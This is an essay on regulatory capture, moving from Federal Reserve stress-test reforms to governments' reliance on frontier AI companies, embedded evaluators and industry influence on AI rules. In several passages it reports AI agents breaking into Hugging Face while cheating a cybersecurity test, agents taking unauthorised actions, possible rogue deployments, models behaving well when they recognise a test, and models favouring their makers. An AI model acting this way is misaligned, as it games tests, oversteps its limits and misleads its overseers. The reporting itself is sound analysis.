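In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' stress capital buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its models. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saying this was the stagnation he had predicted. He wanted buffers that reflected the banks' current risks. But a freeze during the first round of comments is weak evidence about later years, when the Fed will normally have only changes to review.

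On 30 September the board approved the final rules, again by 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Each year the Fed will invite comments on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two most recent results. The Fed expects the changes to cut the year-to-year volatility of requirements by about half without materially affecting total capital (*BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report from TNOnline). On 3 December the trade groups told the court that they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

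Cognitive capture isn't needed to explain why the banks gained so much. They had sued, and the official in charge already agreed with them. Randal Quarles, who held Bowman's post from 2017 to 2021, had also favoured more disclosure.

Averaging results makes requirements less volatile without revealing anything, so it would have met part of the banks' complaint on its own. Barr had suggested a bigger change, in which the Fed would stop using the test to set the buffer. The Fed would set standard buffers instead and could demand more capital from particular banks where necessary. Banks would then have less reason to game the test, but capital requirements would match each bank's risks less closely.

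### Paying people to disagree

If banks report only the mistakes that hurt them, someone else has to look for the rest. In 2011 the legal scholars Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz proposed that agencies use "regulatory contrarians", who are attached to an agency but independent of its leadership. Their job is to find weaknesses in the agency's approach and publicly suggest changes. They can't make rules, so they have to rely on persuasion. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the American tax agency and reports its failings to Congress, has a similar role.

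A contrarian can see how an agency reasons, which outsiders usually can't, and she is harder to silence than an ordinary employee. Segarra had no such protection when she refused to change her finding about Goldman Sachs. But colleagues may learn to ignore a person whose job is to disagree. Raghuram Rajan did not change the IMF's main reports even when he was its chief economist.

Governments can also pay experts outside the agency to represent the public. Robert Jenkins, who chaired a trade association for British investment managers during the 2008 crisis, recalls in the foreword to Pagliari's book that bankers went to Downing Street to advise on a problem they had largely created. Almost nobody from other groups was there to balance their advice. If consumer groups had the money, they could hire people able to check a bank's model, and the regulator would hear from more than just the banks.

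These experts may share the industry's assumptions if they trained in the same places. A government that pays the experts can also choose agreeable ones, or cut their funding when they become a nuisance.

Neither idea appears to have had a test as good as the comparison of federal and state examiners. Schwarcz later studied programmes that represent consumers in American insurance regulation, but case studies can't show what the regulators would have decided without the programmes. An agency could run a better test by sending a random selection of its model approvals to a paid critic, then comparing the performance of those models with that of the others.

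### How strong is the evidence for each remedy?

The ranking below runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest and does not reflect the size of the likely benefit. Cooling-off rules have small estimated effects but rank high, partly because payroll records are easy to study.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A second, stricter agency | Ratings of the same banks on a fixed timetable | Alternating is weaker than having both agencies present |
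| Cooling-off periods | Payroll records for 22 million employees | Little bearing on sincere belief, or on the quality of recruits |
| Training and experienced staff | Differences between American states | Other differences between those states |
| Supervisory models | German banks' understated default estimates, which show why a regulator might want its own | No severe recession against which to check them, and no results yet from publishing them in full |
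| Moving examiners between banks | Laboratory and workplace studies of personal ties | Little direct evidence on examiners |
| Contrarians and funded experts | Case studies | No good comparison with agencies that lack them |

The Fed's new process could soon improve the evidence on two of these. If most of the comments it accepts lead to lower capital requirements, that would support Barr's fear of a ratchet, though some of the old requirements may have been too high. If independent experts also submit comments, researchers could see whether those experts find the mistakes that banks have no reason to mention.

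## How much do governments depend on frontier AI companies for what they know?

Governments get most of what they know about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, from the companies that build it. The Federal Reserve could replace banks' financial models with its own because banks must report what they hold. But officials who want to know what OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, is building usually have to ask. The European Union has been able to demand answers since August 2026, though it has few people to check them. Outsiders who depend on the companies for access have still published findings that embarrassed those companies.

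### Staff and pay

The EU AI Office enforces Europe's rules on general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models but can't order a company to do anything.

The EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, just short of its target of 140, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). Only two of its six units deal with the rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks from agents.

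Gardhouse and colleagues also compared base pay for technical staff, in US dollars:

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–$422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The AI Office's top salary is less than half the low end of the companies' usual range. The comparison is rough because the company figures come from websites where employees report their own salaries. It also leaves out company shares, which would widen the gap. CAISI hires on federal terms, and the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000.

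No government is likely to match the companies' pay, but AISI pays more than the AI Office, which suggests that some of the Office's difficulty in hiring is self-inflicted. The European Commission's slow hiring procedures and its wish to balance nationalities have also left posts empty. It is also unclear where the AI Office will get the computing power to run large tests, whereas AISI has priority access to national supercomputers.

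Some people have worked for both frontier AI companies and government AI institutes. Paul Christiano did safety research at OpenAI, founded the group from which METR grew, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. These careers show where governments find expertise, but not what the officials believed or whether they were lenient with any company. Nobody appears to have studied AI secondments as the British Parliament studied the accountants on loan to the Treasury, so it is hard to know how common they are.

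### Testing by invitation

AISI and CAISI see unreleased models because companies agree to show them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) noted that the American institute had mostly partnered with frontier companies on its evaluations. Such an institute has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, as did the New York Fed examiner who worried about putting Goldman Sachs off. But the examiner had a legal right to answers, which the institute lacks.

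Most other governments are in a similar position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places with no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Among them, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of their public bodies that evaluate AI have the power to act on what they find.

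Companies also set practical limits on outside testers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer said it gave evaluators higher quotas than the public but still capped their use of the model. In another answer, a developer offered not to keep records of testers' sessions, on request and where technically feasible, but warned that this wasn't always possible before release. Those records matter because a company that can read an examiner's questions can prepare its next model for them. Michael Barr had a similar fear about publishing the Fed's stress-test models.

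The EU no longer has to rely on invitations from developers. A developer that expects a model in training to cross the threshold for "systemic risk" must notify the AI Office. Under the code of practice, the developer must also submit its safety framework and, by the time the model goes on sale, a report on its tests and safeguards. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

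These powers make the EU less dependent on the companies' goodwill, but it still depends on their knowledge. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that no regulator has to approve a model before release, and that the code lets developers choose the evaluation methods they consider appropriate. After a serious incident, the developer has to propose what the regulator should do. An AI Office with enough specialists could reject the proposal or run a different test, but one without them may accept the developer's approach, like McCarty's cautious agency.

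Testing a finished model can also come too late. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final version could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in getting more access, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

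### Numbers that only the companies have

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

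6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

This is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer would have to notify the AI Office. Someone who only uses the model can't tell which total is correct. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. The AI Office can ask for both numbers, but it needs its own estimate to suspect that a developer has failed to notify it.

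Outsiders find it even harder to see how companies use their own models, since no customer is involved. Between March and June 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared non-public information, including how they used these models themselves. METR, a nonprofit, thus obtained by agreement information that most governments have no legal power to demand.

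Governments also want to know how much AI research is now automated, because automation might let companies improve their models much faster. Most published figures come from the companies and depend on what they choose to count, since a model might write most of the code while people still decide which experiments to run.

METR has checked some of Anthropic's claims. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report, along with a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. For an earlier review, METR (2025) interviewed key employees. METR tries to mark every conclusion that draws on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they can't check.

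METR's review is much better than taking a company's word, but Anthropic still supplied most of the inside evidence, and METR can ask about missing information only if it notices that something is missing. A government that relies on the review therefore also relies indirectly on Anthropic, much as the IMF may have picked up Wall Street's outlook by trusting the Federal Reserve.

Even an institute that has the model may struggle to measure what the model can do. OpenAI points out that performance depends on the "harness", the surrounding setup that lets a model use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. An institute with a worse harness than the company's could underestimate the model.

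### When the analyst is the company's own product

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies their chatbots for $1. An official facing thousands of pages of comments, the overload that Wagner describes, could use a chatbot to summarise them. But if the comments concern the company that built the chatbot, she would be relying on that company's product to learn what its critics think.

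In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models are lenient toward the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and gave them to 21 models, three from each company, using 25 prompts. In some prompts they asked for a summary, and in others they asked whether the story was a reason to boycott the company. In one they asked whether the company needed more regulation, and in another how regulators should respond.

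Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its tone, its substance and whether it left out anything damaging. Finke and Casper then tested whether each company's models were unusually favourable to that company, adjusting for how favourable each model was overall and how damaging each story was. On their scale, a partiality of 1 would mean that a company's models always treated it as favourably as possible and its rivals as harshly as possible.

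| Company | Partiality | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.59 points |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.04 |

The last column is partiality multiplied by four, the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Chance could easily explain the results for Alibaba, Meta and Google, but not those for the other four companies.

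The effect is small for Anthropic and OpenAI, and an official reading one summary would be unlikely to notice it. But if a whole agency uses the same model, every summary leans the same way and, as with the biased former banker, the error doesn't average out.

Finke and Casper can't say whether the companies intended this. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, or the pattern might come from training on text written by its employees. A keyword search also found signs of doubt that a story was genuine in 22 per cent of Anthropic's models' answers about Anthropic, compared with 9 per cent of their answers about other companies. Some stories described events after the models' training data ended, which would make doubt reasonable, but allowing for this hardly changed the main results.

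For the four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest model tended to show the least. The newer models may be fairer, or they may be better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. The main figures combine all 25 prompts, so they don't show how biased the models are on questions about regulation. The study also didn't measure whether the answers changed readers' minds, or how the models handle technical evidence.

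Finke and Casper advise researchers and journalists to use models from more than one company, or none at all, for politically sensitive work. The same advice would suit officials. Using several companies' models would reduce the effect of loyalty to any single firm, but not the effect of a bias that all the models shared.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. His plan resembles a secondment in reverse, because the outsider works inside the firm. On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise. On 29 September the two companies and other large American AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

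Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

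OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls a pilot. Their tasks are as follows:

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the systems that monitor models |
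| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Apollo Research has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics say OpenAI has not provided it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be brought in before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that evaluators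 can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

These restrictions matter more since OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries CNBC's reporting. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators learn less from employees who are afraid, even those on the approved list.

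The publication rules are more favourable to the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's announced terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

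Because Apollo has the right to disclose a refusal, a sceptical regulator can at least learn that there is something OpenAI won't confirm. OpenAI might have a sound security reason for refusing, so she still can't be sure what to infer. Apollo also can't report a refusal if it never knew to ask.

### Who pays, and who chooses?

The companies choose their own evaluators. The White House accord is voluntary, and neither it nor the September pledges settled who should fund the work, how much evaluators may see or whom they should report to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its programme also supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners. But he notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Altman's earlier promise, and takes the omission as a sign that the company is retreating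 from it.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly but has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab with which they have other significant business. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it hardly depends on Anthropic's fees, but a critical report could damage a partnership it wants to expand.

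METR has less reason to worry about fees. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million in six months, but it still needs the companies' permission to do this work.

Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that hopes for such an offer has a reason to please its client, though refusing one is some evidence of independence.

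A government could remove much of this conflict by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the companies. The evaluators would have less reason to please the firm they examine. But they would still come from a small group of specialists, many of whom have worked at AI companies or might want to.

### Findings the companies would not have chosen

Evaluators have published unfavourable findings despite the risk to their access. METR concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an account of what OpenAI's agents had done. Public institutes have been similarly open. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 AISI reported nineteen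 cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

The companies still had some influence over what METR could reveal. METR wrote a private report for each participant in its Frontier Risk Report and let them approve non-public evidence, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's own summary. A general warning about AI is weak evidence of independence, because the heads of some of these companies give such warnings themselves. The account of the Hugging Face break-in is better evidence, since it concerned failures at a named company that METR hoped to keep working with. METR later got further access to OpenAI, so publishing the account evidently didn't end the relationship.

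Neither METR nor AISI can make a company fix what they find, but other bodies can force companies to disclose more. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the leading AI labs. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state could ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages, including Slack conversations that evaluators embedded at the company can't read.

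## Is there evidence that AI policy already reflects the companies' view of the world?

Lawmakers have modelled some AI rules on the companies' own practices, and politicians often repeat the companies' arguments. But nobody has shown that officials came to believe those arguments because they depended on the companies. The clearest example of borrowing is the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The EU's code of practice and laws in California and New York now call for one. Even these rules reflect more than the companies' views, because independent safety researchers helped devise the frameworks, and much of the industry fought an earlier, stricter bill in California.

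### How companies try to shape the debate

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with people who follow AI policy closely. Most were academics or worked at think tanks and advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staffers. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

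| Route of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management (withholding or selecting facts) | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Agenda-setting means deciding which problems and solutions people discuss. One expert said that developers draw attention to the text and images their models produce, so that police and military uses go ignored. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more figures than anyone else. A bank's risk model can similarly narrow the questions a supervisor asks.

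On status, experts said that politicians wanted to be close to admired executives, and that some executives dismissed outside specialists as out of date. But no interviewee suggested that regulators saw themselves as part of the AI industry, the way Kwak believes many financial regulators saw themselves as part of banking.

Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was. There were few rules to capture in early 2024. The interviewees also did not share a definite idea of the public interest, which is Carpenter's benchmark for judging such rules. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

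The numbers in the table show how many experts thought a route was important, which may not reflect how well the route works. Leaving out company employees avoided a conflict of interest, but it also excluded the people who know what the companies were trying to do.

### What press coverage can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for such tactics in 100 news articles. They drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances. They drew 25 of the articles from a collection that researchers had picked for its relevance to AI regulation. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The two sets look very different:

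| | Hand-picked articles | Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with a revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0% | 15% |

How common lobbying appears therefore depends heavily on who chose the articles. The Reuters figure is no better a measure of how much lobbying goes on, because most lobbying happens in private and a news agency reports mainly public events. Press coverage can show that a company used a tactic on a particular occasion, and it is a good record of the arguments companies make in public. About half the articles contained such an argument, most often that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape.

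The list also includes many entries that don't involve influence over officials. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was evading the law, which covers disputes over privacy, copyright and competition. If a regulator pursues a company for breaking a privacy law, that suggests the regulator isn't captured, however powerful the company may be.

Two people labelled each article separately before agreeing on final labels. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. Discussion settled most of these differences, but the low initial agreement suggests the categories are hard to apply. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't measure the extent of capture or its causes. They still urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion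 than their count supports.

One of their labels, "government adopting industry framing", comes close to describing cognitive capture. It appeared most often alongside the argument that a country must stay competitive. A minister who makes this argument may have learned it from a company, but governments have worried about foreign competition in every industry, and many ministers would have made the argument anyway.

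### Do senators repeat what witnesses tell them?

Hearings give a better view of how ideas pass between people, because the transcripts show who said what and when. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that senators and industry witnesses shared three assumptions: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American AI companies advance American values.

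Her best example concerns the first of these. At the opening hearing, Sam Altman said that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that OpenAI's current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that current systems couldn't do it. He may well have picked up the claim from Altman.

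Another example has the order of events backwards. Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from that testimony. The expression is also so common that neither man needed to borrow it.

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. But her appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes eight of them simply as "tech industry". To reach ten, she would have to add some of the witnesses with partial or past ties to the industry, a group that includes Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, academics well known for warning about AI. She also coded the transcripts alone, so no second reader checked whether the three assumptions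 were as dominant as she thought.

The senators did not accept everything they heard. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said a pause in development wasn't going to happen, even though two of the witnesses at that hearing, Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for one. He seems to have taken the danger much more seriously than the proposed remedy. Leach attributes this to the belief that AI is inevitable, but Blumenthal could also have judged that a pause lacked the votes to pass.

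### Do companies supply most of the evidence?

If companies were using their expertise to dominate an agency's record, one might expect their written comments to cite a lot of research. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 40 American federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They excluded duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, which reduced 13,698 submissions to 2,664. They then used an AI model to extract citations and compared them across kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

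| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Implied citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The last column multiplies the ratios by the estimate for businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, while businesses mostly cited websites.

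These results count against a simple form of information capture, in which companies prevail because their comments contain more evidence than anyone else's. They are less informative about the overload that Wagner describes, which depends on the total amount of material an agency has to read. Businesses submitted the most comments, 709, and Tran and colleagues excluded appended reports and other supplementary attachments, which might make up much of that material.

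A company can also describe its own test results without citing anything, and officials may have no other source for them. A count of citations would miss these descriptions, as well as anything the company leaves out. Information overload came up in only one of Wei and colleagues' interviews, while information management came up in nine. One expert gave the example of OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Selective reporting therefore looks like a more serious worry in AI than excessive detail, though the evidence is a few experts' opinions.

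Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 organisations, 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. An official who relies on the comments may be hearing a lot from a few organisations, most of which don't build AI.

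Nobody knows what the officials thought of the comments. Tran and colleagues could not measure their effect because many of the dockets have not yet led to a rule. They point to a 2026 article by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, which found that when an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time.

### From company policy to legal duty

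Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as models became capable of more serious harm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one.

Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had expected this. One complained that voluntary policies like Anthropic's in effect set the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the government to write the company's existing practices into law, because compliance would cost it little while competitors would have to catch up.

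The legal versions differ in detail but share the same basic design:

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who decides when a risk is too high? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (July 2025), which companies choose whether to sign | Write a framework, send it to the AI Office and follow it | The developer, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny |
| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer |
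| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025, then amended to resemble California's law) | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer |

These rules make a voluntary promise enforceable. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework used to risk only embarrassment but can now be fined up to $1 million per violation.

The arrangement resembles letting a bank use its own risk model, but California's version gives the company more discretion. Under Basel II, regulators set the formula that turned a bank's risk estimate into a capital requirement. Under SB 53, a developer both estimates the danger and decides how to respond. Suppose its framework requires extra safeguards once a model can guide a novice through half the steps of making a dangerous virus. The company chose that threshold, and it also designs and runs the test. If it later raises the threshold to 70 per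 cent, it has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission, whereas a German bank needed its supervisor's approval before using its own model to calculate its capital requirement.

Mistakes would also be harder to find than in banking, where Behn and colleagues could check banks' estimates against actual defaults. A framework that underestimates the risk of a catastrophe could look sound for years because catastrophes are rare.

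The European code gives officials more power, since the AI Office can question a company's framework and demand changes. The code also names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework three months before the code appeared, so on that point the drafters did not simply copy the companies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework two months after the code appeared, which may mean that the code influenced the company.

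Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues argue that the code became weaker with each draft, until protections for human rights were optional. This is what we would expect if the companies' pressure worked. But Meta refused to sign the final version, so the drafters had not given every company what it wanted.

California's history also looks more like political bargaining than legislators adopting the industry's view. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which relied on safety plans written by the companies but also required yearly outside audits and let the attorney general sue over serious harm. Much of the industry campaigned against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later legislators passed the milder SB 53, perhaps because they thought he would sign it rather than because their views had changed.

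A regulator with little knowledge of its own might also start from the companies' frameworks because nothing else existed. McCarty's cautious agency would do so without trusting the companies at all. The shared design is good evidence that governments depended on the industry's practice, but it doesn't show what officials thought of that practice.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards, particularly for "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. These standards carry the same presumption of compliance as ETSI's. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing them.

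Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55 per cent of the 143 members it counted on the committee came from companies or consultancies, and only 9 per cent from civil society. The standards bodies usually answer such criticism by saying that their process is open and based on consensus, that members take part through national delegations, and that European groups representing consumers, workers and small firms have a right to participate. National bodies also cast the final votes.

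Both descriptions can be accurate, since the national bodies that vote may still depend on company experts, as they do in telecoms. But the headcount is a crude measure because it combines consultants, who may have many kinds of clients, with employees of the companies that will have to comply. It also doesn't show who wrote the text. Many firms at 3GPP meetings submit nothing, so a record of contributions to JTC 21 would be much more informative than a list of its members.

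One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing down work on AI standards. The European standards have run late, but this could be due either to deliberate delay or to the difficulty of getting dozens of delegations to agree on a subject that keeps changing. If companies are stalling, they are using pressure, which can work even if nobody on the committee shares their view.

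### Incumbents, safety researchers and threatened professions

Other critics accept that outsiders have shaped AI policy but think the result is too much regulation. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models, and critics accused him of trying to keep smaller rivals out. That September Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more generally that rules written for a particular technology tend to protect incumbents, because the biggest firms are best organised to influence them. He would rather rely on existing law, such as rules on fraud and compensation for harm.

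Congress never enacted the licensing plan, and the laws that passed fit this account poorly. SB 53 applies its framework requirement only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so start-ups avoid most of the cost. Large companies also helped to defeat SB 1047, although they should have welcomed it if this account were right.

The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues. One expert doubted that companies wanted to keep out rivals, because the companies' products were not yet commercially successful, but that reason is much weaker now. Another thought that regulation added little to the barrier already created by billion-dollar training runs. That argument is still good for developers of frontier models, but weaker for firms that build on other companies' models.

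A different charge is that policy reflects the outlook of people who fear an AI catastrophe. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that prioritised such risks, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Two months later it reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund congressional staff through another programme. Officials could therefore have learned about AI from advisers with either kind of backing. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. Those offices may have understood the subject better, or they may have absorbed the assumptions of whoever trained their advisers.

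Safety researchers influenced the frameworks. The group that became METR promoted the idea in 2023 and advised Anthropic on its policy. California's law concentrates on catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. That emphasis matches the researchers' concerns and leaves out bias and surveillance, which worried several of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

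The companies' interests and the researchers' outlook can also align. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in a 2025 paper that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit the companies. A safety researcher may sincerely recommend a framework that a company supports because it is the cheapest option. Many people have worked in both groups, so it may not be clear which one an idea belongs to.

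*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator because frontier companies might capture it, even without corruption, and so might the industries and professions that AI threatens, including education, health care, law and the media. As a small example, when the Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the future of journalism, three of the four witnesses represented publishers or broadcasters. They had relevant knowledge and a great deal to lose, as the AI companies did at the other hearings.

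### What would tell these accounts apart?

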